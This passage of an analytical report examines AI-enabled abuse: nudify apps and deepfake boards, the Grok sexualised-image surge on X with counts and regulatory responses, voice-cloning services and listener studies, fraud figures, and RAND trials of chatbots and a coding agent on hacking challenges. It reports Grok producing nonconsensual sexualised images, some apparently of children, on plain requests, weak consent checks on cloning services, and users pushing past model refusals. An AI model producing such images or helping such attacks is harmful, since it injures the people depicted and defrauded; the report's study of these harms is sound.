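None of these audits measured how many teenagers use the apps. For ethical and legal reasons, Williams left out apps that did not require users or subjects to be adults, so that sample omits the apps most open to children. Researchers can survey teenagers directly, but the results depend heavily on how the question is worded. If they ask whether pupils have heard of a case at their school, a single incident in a school of 1,000 could produce 1,000 positive answers. Asking whether pupils have made such an image or been the target of one comes closer to measuring abuse,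 though some will not admit to making one and others will not know they were targeted.

Totals from child-protection hotlines, which take reports of sexual images of children, can rise simply because a large company has started scanning its files or because a hotline has switched from counting web pages to counting individual images. The label "AI-related" can also cover photographs of real abuse that a company finds in its training data, which are serious but are not evidence that anyone used a nudify app. A jump in such a total is weak evidence about the apps unless the hotline separates AI-made images from other material and keeps its method the same from year to year.

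### How much of the growth the apps explain

Demand for sexual deepfakes was rising before nudify sites became a large business. Requests on MrDeepFakes more than tripled between 2021 and late 2023, and by then its videos had drawn over 1.5 billion views. Only 657 users had uploaded more than 95% of the videos, so a few hundred fairly skilled people can evidently supply a huge audience without any help from novices. But most of the videos showed celebrities, so they are weak evidence of how many people would make a sexual picture of a colleague if it were easy.

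The apps and the better models arrived at almost the same time, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Open-weight image models spread from late 2022. According to Graphika research cited by ISD, the trade moved during 2023 from custom work on niche forums to automated businesses, and spam containing referral links to these businesses rose by more than 2,000% on platforms including Reddit and X. The rise in spam shows that sellers were trying harder to find customers, but it doesn't show whether they succeeded.

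Still pictures do not seem to require better models, since many of the nudify programs that Ding and Suresh described run on older code. But video made up a third of the files on the 4chan board, and an open-weight model called Wan produced about two-thirds of the videos. Users there shared a guide to running Wan at home that explained how to make a clip in 5 minutes instead of 50. The growth in video depended on a better model and on people willing to install it, although the guide is itself a simple form of packaging.

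More reporting of incidents could explain some of the apparent growth in cases. The number of news items in ISD's sample rose from 3,307 in December 2025 to 18,510 in January 2026, during the controversy over Grok. After so much coverage, victims, parents and schools are more likely to recognise an incident and report it. Estimates of traffic to nudify sites don't depend on anyone coming forward, so they aren't inflated in the same way, though the coverage may have sent some curious people to the sites.

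The other main objection is that committed users look down on the apps. MrDeepFakes moderators called low-quality work "cheapfakes", and creators on 4chan often run models themselves. Cui and colleagues found that 61 named creators had posted about a fifth of all the files on the board, and one of them had posted 780. They also attributed 42.4% of the fully AI-generated images to the Stable Diffusion family. People did not necessarily make those images on their own computers, because the detection software identifies only the model, and many nudify sites say they use open-source models too.

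Apps probably matter most to people who cannot make the pictures themselves, because they can pay for an app instead of relying on someone to answer a request. On the 4chan board, 22.6% of requests led to a matching picture, compared with the 0.4% that Medeiros and colleagues found in another 4chan thread. The difference is partly because Cui and colleagues counted any sexual AI image of the same person in the thread, even if it was not a direct reply. Even by this generous measure, more than 13,000 requests went unanswered in six weeks.

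A rough comparison suggests that the apps also produce more pictures than the board does. The board's 24,105 files in 41 days amount to about 17,600 a month. If only one in every 1,000 of the 40 million monthly visitors to nudify sites made a single abusive image, the sites would produce 40,000 images a month. But skilled users also share their work in private groups on Discord and Telegram, and neither ISD nor Cui and colleagues could count what they make there.

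## A one-click feature on a large platform: Grok on X

Unlike a nudify app, which has to find its customers, the chatbot Grok already had them, because its developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, also owns the social network X and had given Grok an account there. Users only had to tag the account under a photograph and say what to change, and this was free up to a daily limit, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Between late December 2025 and mid-January 2026, outsiders counted the images while the feature, its publicity, its price and its rules all changed within days of one another, which makes the episode a natural experiment, though a messy one.

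### The sequence of changes

Grok had this capability before the surge. Ding and colleagues cite a May 2025 report by the news site 404 Media that Grok would edit images to remove women's clothes, in public on X. The European non-profit AI Forensics found that such requests escalated throughout December. The timeline in its *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) records that the Grok account posted an apology on 28 December for sexualised images of two girls aged between 12 and 16.

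On 29 December, X introduced a feature for altering real photographs, The Independent reported. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. Interest then surged, according to the *New York Times* investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

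X restricted the account's image generation to paying users on 8 January, according to the newspaper, or 9 January, according to most other sources. On 14 January, it announced that nobody, paying or not, could use the account to put real people in revealing clothing.

### Counting the images

Conger and colleagues took their totals from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. The Grok account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. The daily average rose 14-fold, from about 35,000 to about 490,000.

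To estimate how many of the 4.4 million images were sexual, the journalists ran two AI models on 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January. The first model picked out images containing women, and the second judged whether those images were sexual. The journalists then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women, and they describe this estimate as conservative.

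The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, used a much smaller random sample of 20,000 images. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH then applied these shares to all 4.6 million images the account had made in CCDH's slightly longer study period. CCDH estimated that 3,002,712 were sexualised, including 23,338 that likely showed children.

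Those totals are less exact than they look. If the sample was random, sampling error could shift the first by about 30,000 either way, which hardly matters. The second rests on only 101 images, so its range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Neither range accounts for software errors in classifying images or estimating ages. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but CCDH's figure is a central estimate, not a minimum. CCDH's category of sexualised images may also be broader than the legal definition of child sexual abuse material.

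Two other researchers measured how much of Grok's output was sexual. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026), working for AI Forensics, collected 20,000 images from the eight days ending 1 January and had an AI model describe them. Genevieve Oh, who studies deepfakes, analysed the Grok account's images from one day in early January.

| Who counted | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
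| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1–7 January | Images of women that an AI model judged sexual | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | Anyone in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similar, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |
| Genevieve Oh | One day in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | 85% |

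The newspaper's figure of 1.8 million is lower than CCDH's 3 million mostly because the newspaper counted only images of women, while CCDH also counted images of men and children. According to The Independent, CCDH's figure for women was almost two million, so the two teams came within about 10% of each other despite using different software and definitions. CCDH's definition is also broad enough to include a picture of a man in swimming trunks, even if he asked for it himself.

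Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, reports that Oh found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour from Grok, against an average of 79 on the five other leading deepfake websites. But outsiders can count only the images a site displays, and a nudify app normally shows an image only to its customer. The comparison is therefore a better guide to how many images each site published than to how many its users made.

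### What the 14-fold rise can show

The 14-fold figure covers all images, including harmless ones, and nobody published a matching count of sexual images for the nine days before Musk's posts. In Bouchaud's sample, about 81% of the people in minimal attire were women, so sexualised images of women made up around 43% of the sample. If that share held throughout the earlier period, there were about 134,000 such images, and the rise to 1.8 million was 13-fold. If the earlier share was only 10%, the rise was 58-fold. The earlier share is uncertain because the sample runs to 1 January and may consist largely of images from the first two days of the surge.

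The cause of the rise is even harder to establish. Two of the nine baseline days came after the new feature appeared, and people had been tagging Grok under photographs for months before that. The change on 31 December was in publicity, when Musk posted to a huge audience about what the tool could do and presented it as a joke. DeepNude's creator withdrew it within a day when it drew sudden attention in 2019, but anyone who heard about Grok could join in by typing one short sentence. The most likely explanation is that Musk's posts set off the surge and that it grew so large because taking part was so easy. Dividing the rise between the two causes would require knowing how much the same posts would have increased use of a tool that took an afternoon to install.

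The feature's design also makes it hard to separate packaging from publicity. Bouchaud found that 95.3% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies, and the pictures appeared in the same threads, so each picture showed other users that the request worked and how to word it. A nudify website has to pay promoters for such demonstrations. The surge was also worldwide, so there was no obvious group of unaffected users from which to build a synthetic control.

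There is better evidence that many people took part. The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from 8,500 users, or about 2.4 images each. The true average must be higher, since the sample missed some of what these users made, but the images did not come from just a few prolific accounts. Most of these users needed no particular skill. AI Forensics notes that plain requests worked, so users did not have to get around any safeguard.

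The AI model recognised a public figure in only 6% of the images, and Bouchaud infers that the great majority showed ordinary users or minor influencers. Most victims on MrDeepFakes were celebrities, whereas anyone who had posted a photograph on X could become a victim, and the resulting picture appeared under their own post.

None of the four counts in the table measures consent. Some people asked for pictures of themselves, and some pictures showed invented characters. Bouchaud's data suggest that these were a minority, because 97.5% of the replies mentioning Grok came from someone other than the author of the original post. But that figure includes people who were only asking Grok a question. The AI-detection company Copyleaks did try to judge consent, and Indicator quotes its conservative estimate of roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, the first day of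 the surge. That is far below the later totals, but it covers only the images Copyleaks observed that day.

### The paywall and the block

The restrictions are a better test of the effect of ease of use than the surge, because they made the tool harder to use while it was still in the news. Verified users, who are mostly paying subscribers, accounted for 22% of the images that AI Forensics tracked before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If subscribers had kept generating images at the same rate and nobody new had signed up, the number of public images would have fallen by 78%. Conger and colleagues report only that the number fell significantly.

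The paywall added both a price and a risk of being identified, so the fall cannot be attributed to either alone. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, told Nolan that the risk of being identified was small because people can easily give false details and use temporary payment methods. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whom users had targeted, said that many of the accounts responsible were already verified.

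The paywall was also incomplete on X itself. On 9 January, The Verge's *The latest on Grok’s gross AI deepfakes problem* (2026) reported that the Grok account no longer made pictures for free in replies, but any user could still access Grok's image-editing tools elsewhere on the platform.

The block on revealing edits seems to have greatly changed what the public saw. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in late December to below 10% by 13–14 January. X announced the block only on the 14th, so either it had started tightening its filters earlier or the paywall had already changed who was requesting images and what they requested. If the total number of images fell by 78% and the sexual share fell from 50% to 10%, the number of sexual images in public replies would have fallen by about 96%.

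xAI changed who could use the feature and which requests it would carry out, and most of the visible abuse stopped within a week. Nothing in these reports suggests that this required a new model. Conger and colleagues found that the account now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

### The app and the website

The January limits applied to Grok on X. xAI also offered the image generator through a separate app and website, where only the user sees the result unless they share it. Bloomberg Law found that the app still made pictures without a subscription after the paywall took effect. The 14 January announcement did not mention the app, which was then fifth among free apps in Apple's store, according to Sherwood News. AI Forensics and *WIRED* found far more explicit material there than on X, including full nudity and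 sexual acts.

The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports the results of a Reuters test of the chatbot. Nine reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok produced them for 45 of 55 requests (82%) on 14–16 January and for 29 of 43 (67%) on 27–28 January. With so few requests, the drop could be chance. The same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama produced no images. People had obtained bikini pictures from ChatGPT and Gemini before, but evidently not just by asking in this way.

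These tests show what the chatbot would do when asked, but they do not measure how often people asked. AI Forensics also examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok, and the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Outsiders cannot draw a random sample of private use, so this finding is weak evidence about the typical user. It is unknown how much of the abuse stopped in January and how much moved to the app, another of the company's products.

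Later checks still found sexual deepfakes on X, though far fewer than in January. A statement by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, quotes an NBC News investigation that found dozens of AI-made sexual images and videos of real people posted publicly on X over about a month in spring 2026 (NCOSE, 2026). The real number is presumably higher, since reporters counted only what they came across. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on Grok's own platform.

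### National blocks and investigations

Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, and Indonesia has since lifted its ban, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026). The blocks came three or four days after the paywall and two days before X announced its own block. None of the counts separates images by country, so the bans' separate effect cannot be determined. They may have mattered more as pressure on the company. PBS reported that X's January announcement included location-based limits on revealing images where the law prohibits them.

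French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and California's attorney general began investigating xAI on 14 January. Vergnolle links to a March report in *Le Monde* that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. That suspicion is unproven, but on 6 January X's head of product said that four days that month had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

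The British regulator Ofcom opened its case on 12 January and had not reached a provisional decision nine months later. In *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, Ofcom narrows the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content and promises more news before the end of the year. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

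The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December, the week a separate EU ban on nudify tools took effect. Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and argues that it should have, because the chatbot is either part of X or a closely related system. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

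Both cases cover X, where public output fell sharply, but not Grok's app and website, where the chatbot kept producing sexualised images. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone service, because British online safety law generally does not cover pictures that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the web. The law does cover pornographic pictures, but for those it requires the service to check users' ages. AI Forensics pointed out in January that the Digital Services Act did not cover Grok's app and website either. Britain's data protection regulator is less restricted, and on 3 February it began investigating whether X and xAI used people's personal data lawfully in developing and running Grok.

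## Voice cloning services

A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, made from a recording of them. There is good evidence that cloning has become easy and that listeners often fail to recognize it, but very little about how much fraud it has caused. Clones usually reach victims in private phone calls, so they are harder for outsiders to count than Grok's images, which appeared in public.

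### From a recording to a clone

According to *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025), a cloning system has two main parts, an encoder that turns a recording into a compact representation of the voice and a decoder that applies it to new text or to another recording. Applying it to text is called text-to-speech. Applying it to another recording is called voice conversion, which *When voices can be cloned* defines as changing the sound of the speaker while keeping the words. Text-to-speech is enough for a recorded message, since it needs only a typed script, while voice conversion lets a caller speak in their own words.

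The representation is a list of numbers, and two lists that point in nearly the same direction belong to similar voices. Researchers usually measure this with cosine similarity, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 for lists pointing the same way and −1 for lists pointing in opposite directions. A service can use the same measure to check whether two recordings come from one person.

A short recording is enough to clone a voice because the developer has already trained the system on many other voices. NaturalSpeech 2, a research system, was trained on 44,000 hours of audio, or about five years of continuous sound, and can imitate a new speaker without further training.

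In 2018, researchers at Google published a design that could imitate a new speaker from a few seconds of speech, and by 2019 code based on it was public. Users still had to install the code, get several programs to work together and put up with rough results. Some companies held back their later systems. Microsoft, for example, decided not to release its VALL-E 2 model, according to the journalist Thomas Claburn.

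Other companies sold similar services through a website. Speechify, which began with software for reading text aloud, now makes a clone in the browser from a clip of 5 to 60 seconds. Users still have to install open-weight speech models such as CosyVoice 2, but they don't need anyone's permission to use them.

### Early misuse

ElevenLabs, a start-up, opened its cloning service to the public in January 2023. Within days, 4chan users were posting clips of racist and violent remarks in cloned celebrity voices. The company then limited cloning to paying customers.

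On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of Democrats received a phone message that discouraged them from voting, in an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice made with ElevenLabs. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, arranged it. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that Paul Carpenter, a magician and hypnotist, made the 40-second recording for $150, using the service, which cost as little as $5 a month.

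The penalties mostly concerned the phone calls rather than the cloned voice. The FCC (2024), the American telecommunications regulator, proposed fining Kramer $6 million for disguising the number the calls came from. It adopted the fine that September under the Truth in Caller ID Act, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the regulator had first sought (WBUR, 2024). In June 2025 a state jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, though he had admitted arranging the message (Ramer, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*).

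Carpenter's part shows how cheap a usable clone had become. The case is weaker evidence that cloning made the operation possible, because a human impressionist could have recorded the same 40-second message. Kramer also knew how political campaigns worked and had found a company to carry the calls. The aim was to keep people at home, so the operation didn't involve collecting money.

### How services check for consent

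The best-known test of these services is Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, published in March 2025. Researchers at the American consumer organisation tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio on Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify only required them to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to use the voice.

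Resemble AI asked for a live recording, but its system accepted prerecorded speech. Descript asked for a spoken consent statement. NBC Miami calls this somewhat effective, since faking the statement generally takes a clone from another service, while IT Brew (2025) reports that Consumer Reports considered it easy to bypass. Both assessments can be right, because the check stops someone who has only Descript but is less useful when other services will clone anyone's voice.

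ElevenLabs charged $5 and Resemble AI charged $1 to create a custom voice clone. Descript, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify charged nothing and, Claburn notes, required only a name and an email address to open an account.

Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared for the group, describes a new test of Speechify. The service now asks users to read out a script, but it doesn't check that the recording contains those words. Users still tick a box, and nobody verifies who they are. When the students entered the text of well-known scams, including a grandchild asking for bail and a boss asking for gift cards, the service read them all out. The students also had a clone of Biden's voice repeat the New Hampshire message.

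The Consumer Federation of America is asking regulators to act against Speechify, so it has a reason to make the results look as bad as possible. But the tests are simple and easy for others to repeat. They don't show how many customers use the service for fraud or whether the other five companies have improved.

JikGuard's *Most AI voice cloning tools aren't safe from scammers, Consumer Reports finds* lists stronger checks that Consumer Reports recommends, including a spoken script, traceable payment details, watermarks and a block on certain voices. These checks serve different purposes, and each has a weakness.

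| Check | What it can establish | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tick-box | The user has promised that they have permission | Lying costs nothing |
| Spoken consent phrase | Someone with this voice has said these words | The service may not compare the words or the voice, and a clone from elsewhere may pass |
| Identity check | Who opened the account | It doesn't prove that the voice's owner agreed, and the documents may be stolen |
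| Blocked voices | The voice is not on a list of public figures | Private people are not on the list |
| Watermark (a hidden signal in the audio) | Which service made the clip | Someone answering a phone has no detector, and other services may add no watermark |
| Tracing through payment | Which customer made the clip | It helps only after the harm, and the card may be stolen |
| Filter on the text | The script is not an obvious scam | A short, ordinary message gives a filter little to catch |

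A consent phrase is technically easier to check than a list of blocked voices because the service has to make only one comparison, between the person reading the phrase and the person in the sample. A list of 1,000 blocked voices requires 1,000 comparisons for every upload. If each had a 1% chance of a false match, an innocent customer would match ten blocked voices on average. To turn away only about 1% of innocent customers, the service would need a false-match rate of roughly one in 100,000 per comparison, and at that setting it would miss more of the blocked voices.

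Blocking the cloning of public figures' voices would have helped against the Biden call, but it doesn't protect a grandmother from a scammer using her grandson's voice. Requiring a spoken consent phrase protects against both kinds of misuse, provided the service checks it properly. Someone running an open-weight model at home can leave out all of these measures.

### Whether listeners can tell

Barrington and colleagues ran the most useful experiment for judging consumer services, because they used ElevenLabs' instant cloning, the kind of tool a novice would choose. They cloned the voices of 220 speakers and recruited two groups of listeners online, 604 people in total.

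The first group heard two clips at a time and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices were artificial. The median listener answered "same" every time when both clips were real and came from one person, 83.3% of the time when one clip was a clone, and 11.1% of the time when the clips came from two people with similar voices. The 11.1% figure shows that listeners weren't just answering "same" to everything.

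The second group heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. They did better with longer clips. The clips averaged only about five seconds, so people may be better at spotting a clone on a scam call, which can last much longer.

Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures, with clones from the commercial system Cartesia Sonic 3. Listeners mistook two real recordings of one speaker for different people 31% of the time. When they heard a clone next to a real recording of the person it imitated, they judged the voices to be different people 41% of the time, only about 10 percentage points more often.

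Differences in the recordings probably explain much of the gap between the two studies. Tang and Groh took their clips from different interviews and podcasts, in which a person's voice and the sound quality vary. The speakers in the earlier study recorded their clips for a single dataset through the same web application, which made two real clips easy to match.

Listeners also struggle to tell AI voices from human ones in the opening of a scam call. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people 16 clips of bank, tax and prize scams, half read by humans and half by AI. The listeners were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. For five of the eight human recordings, most listeners answered that the voice was AI. The exact figure means little because the sample was tiny, with only two human speakers and two AI voices. The AI voices were stock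 voices that did not imitate anyone.

Listeners did somewhat better in earlier experiments. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites a large test in English and Mandarin in which listeners spotted about 73% of the fakes, and hearing examples first helped only slightly. Barrington and colleagues point out that such studies did not use the best commercial tools. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake voices but did not improve detection.

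Spotting cloned voices better than chance gives a listener little practical help. Suppose that one in every 1,000 urgent calls that seem to come from a relative uses a cloned voice (an invented figure). Out of 100,000 such calls, listeners as good as those in Barrington and colleagues' study would suspect 61 of the 100 fakes, but also about 32,600 of the 99,900 real calls. Somebody who hung up whenever a voice sounded artificial would mostly hang up on real relatives. Calling the relative back on a known number works much better, because it doesn't depend on hearing the difference.

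None of these experiments tested the situation that worries people most, a frightened parent hearing a child's voice over the phone. In about 78% of Tang and Groh's judgments, the listener did not correctly name the real speaker. Familiarity with the voice might help a parent notice a small flaw or lead them to dismiss one. Fear and a poor connection would probably make a cloned voice harder to detect.

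### What the fraud figures count

The FBI only recently began publishing a figure for AI in its annual count of internet crime complaints. Its *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) lists 22,364 AI-related complaints and $893 million in losses. The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if it refers to AI at all. The count could therefore include someone who lost money in a fake scheme for investing in AI companies, but it would exclude someone who never realised that a voice was cloned.

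Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the $893 million and has little to do with fake phone calls from relatives. Some of these schemes use fake celebrity voices, but the figure also includes schemes in which chatbots write messages to victims. The table compares AI-related losses with all reported losses for five types of fraud.

| Type of fraud, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | Share |
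|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (tricking a company into sending a payment) | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other abuse of trust | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Impersonating government officials | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |

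Victims reported losing over $5 million in 2025 to "distress" scams, in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble. This is the closest available figure for losses to family voice cloning. The FBI says that criminals use voice cloning in such scams, but it doesn't state how many of these callers did. The scam also predates the technology, and many people have been fooled by a stranger who cried on the phone and let them guess the name.

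The trends in losses don't clearly point to cloning either. Losses to government impersonation roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, from $406 million to $798 million, but only 260 of the 32,424 complaints mentioned AI. Losses to business email compromise, where an imitation of the boss's voice would be useful, rose by just 3% between 2023 and 2025. A rise in impersonation fraud is therefore poor evidence of a rise in cloning, although cloning could still play a large hidden role because victims may not recognise a cloned voice.

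The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received more than a million consumer reports of "imposter scams" in 2025, with losses up by nearly 20% to $3.5 billion. It does not count voice cloning separately, and many of these scams involve no voice. The FTC (2026) attributes part of a 40% rise in reports of fake government officials to text messages about unpaid road tolls. Across all kinds of fraud, social media was the contact method with the largest losses, at more than $2.1 billion, according to Quartz (2026).

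The FTC reports that losses to imposter scams have nearly tripled since 2020, but that period starts well before ElevenLabs opened. Larger individual losses partly explain the recent rise in total fraud losses. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* quotes an official who cites a sharp increase in people losing $100,000 or more. The official says reported losses are a fraction of the real ones, so changes in people's willingness to report could also affect the totals.

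Companies that sell detection tools are often more definite. Rahul Sood of Pindrop, one such company, said in Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) that the pace of these scams and the believability of the voices had fundamentally changed. Pindrop may well see attacks that are never reported to the FBI, but it also profits from concern about them, and its customers are not a random sample of the public. Statements like this are a reason to look for better data. Fraud agencies could start by asking every victim whether the caller sounded like a particular person they knew, and by testing any saved voicemails for signs of cloning.

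### A target, a story and a way to get paid

A cloned voice is only one part of a scam. The caller also has to find someone with money, learn whose voice that person would trust, and get a recording of that voice and the right phone number. The caller then needs a story that explains why the money is urgent and why the victim mustn't check with anyone, and an account or cryptocurrency wallet that can receive the payment before anyone stops it.

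Axios describes a call to Gary Schildhorn, a lawyer in Philadelphia, from someone who sounded exactly like his son and said he needed bail after a car crash. Schildhorn was ready to pay, but he discovered the scam when his real son contacted him before he had sent any money. A victim's memory of a voice can't establish whether it was a clone or a good actor.

Fraudsters often fail to collect the money even after the victim has sent it. In 2025 the FBI tried to have banks freeze transfers in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion, and the banks froze $679 million (58%) in time. Somebody had reported these cases quickly enough to make them worth pursuing, so the share frozen across all fraud must be much lower.

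Many successful scams don't need voice cloning, which helps only when the victim knows how the impersonated person should sound. Scammers posing as support staff and government officials, often from call centres, took more than $2.9 billion from Americans in 2025. Their victims had never heard the supposed bank employee or tax inspector before.

This suggests that cheap cloning helps established fraudsters more than novices. Improving one step of a fraud achieves little if another step still stops most attempts. A novice can buy the same clone as an organised group for a few dollars, but lacks the group's lists of targets, practised callers and accounts to receive the money.

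Further packaging could narrow that difference. Bhatti and colleagues describe ViKing, a research system that combines a language model, synthetic speech and a telephone connection so that software holds the whole conversation. In controlled experiments, it got a substantial share of participants to reveal sensitive information. A product like that would do much of the storytelling, but its user would still have to choose the targets and collect the money.

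## Chatbots and coding agents in the hands of unskilled hackers

Hacking, like a voice-cloning scam, usually takes several steps. In a randomised trial that began in late 2025, chatbots did little to help people complete a whole attack. A few months later, a coding agent completed the same attacks almost unaided. The evidence from real offenders is also mixed. Members of criminal forums had found little use for AI by the end of 2025, but investigators have since traced break-ins at 14 or more companies to a man with few skills who used a coding agent.

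### A trial with chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that RAND, an American research organisation, ran for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. The trial ran between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants, from novices to people with some cybersecurity background. RAND randomly gave half of them access to leading AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the other half worked without AI.

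The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, which UK AISI describes as finding and exploiting weaknesses in a target system to retrieve hidden "flags". They covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. RAND arranged them into three attack chains, each forming a complete attack.

AI raised the completion rate on the easiest chain by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimated gains were not statistically significant, so they could plausibly be due to chance.

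An invented example shows how an 18-point gain can be statistically insignificant. Suppose 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, and 38% of the first group finished, compared with 20% of the second. The standard error of the difference is √(0.38 × 0.62/40 + 0.2 × 0.8/40), or about 10 points. The 95% range then runs from just below zero to about 37 points, so the result is consistent with no benefit or with a near-tripling of the completion rate. The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because each group's gain has its own error. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI helps novices most, and it does not rule out a large benefit on easy attacks.

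The novices' gain was largest on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue. Schachner (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, similarly reports from a small case study that an agent made the early stages less taxing for novices by giving them an overview and a structure. Such help hardly matters in an experiment if people get stuck later, but it may matter more outside one, because would-be offenders who give up in the first hour never attempt an attack.

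Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were not significant either. They also cover only people who finished, so if AI enabled some weaker novices to finish who otherwise would not have, their slow times would make AI look less useful than it was.

A large hacking contest produced the opposite pattern. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day event with 36 challenges, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams did much better with agents, while less-skilled teams did worse. But the contest did not assign agents at random, and weak teams may have been especially keen to try them. The RAND trial is better evidence of causation, though it tested chatbots rather than agents.

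The model refused at least one request from half of the RAND participants with AI (roughly 39 people), and 40% of those (roughly 16) needed three or more follow-up messages. The refusals slowed them down, according to Aguirre and colleagues, but no one can tell from the trial how many more would have finished without refusals, because RAND did not assign them at random and the participants who got furthest may have asked for the most dangerous help.

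### The same challenges with a coding agent

RAND then gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the newer models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code solved each one in under an hour, whereas the human participants had been given eight hours. The whole set cost less than $20 in model fees. The researchers used simple instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

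This result doesn't isolate the effect of packaging a model as an agent, because the model also changed and RAND tested only two of the four possible combinations of model and packaging.

| | Models of August 2025 | Models of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot** | Almost nobody finished the harder chains | Not tested |
| **Coding agent** | Not tested | Solved every challenge |

Testing either missing combination of model and tool would help. Claude Code was already in use in 2025, so RAND could run it with an older model. If that failed, better models would explain most of the change, whereas success would mean that packaging explains most of it.

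Other measurements suggest that both matter. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports on tests by Lyptus Research, which rates a hacking task by how long it would take a human expert. The length of task that the best models complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, reaching about three hours with Opus 4.6. At that pace, the length would have grown about 2.6-fold between August 2025 and April 2026.

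In the same tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex improved 3.4-fold, from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours, when the researchers let it use ten million tokens instead of two million. Someone copying commands and error messages in and out of a chat window would struggle to use ten million tokens, but an agent can do so on its own. Packaging can therefore let an unskilled user benefit from ability that the model already had.

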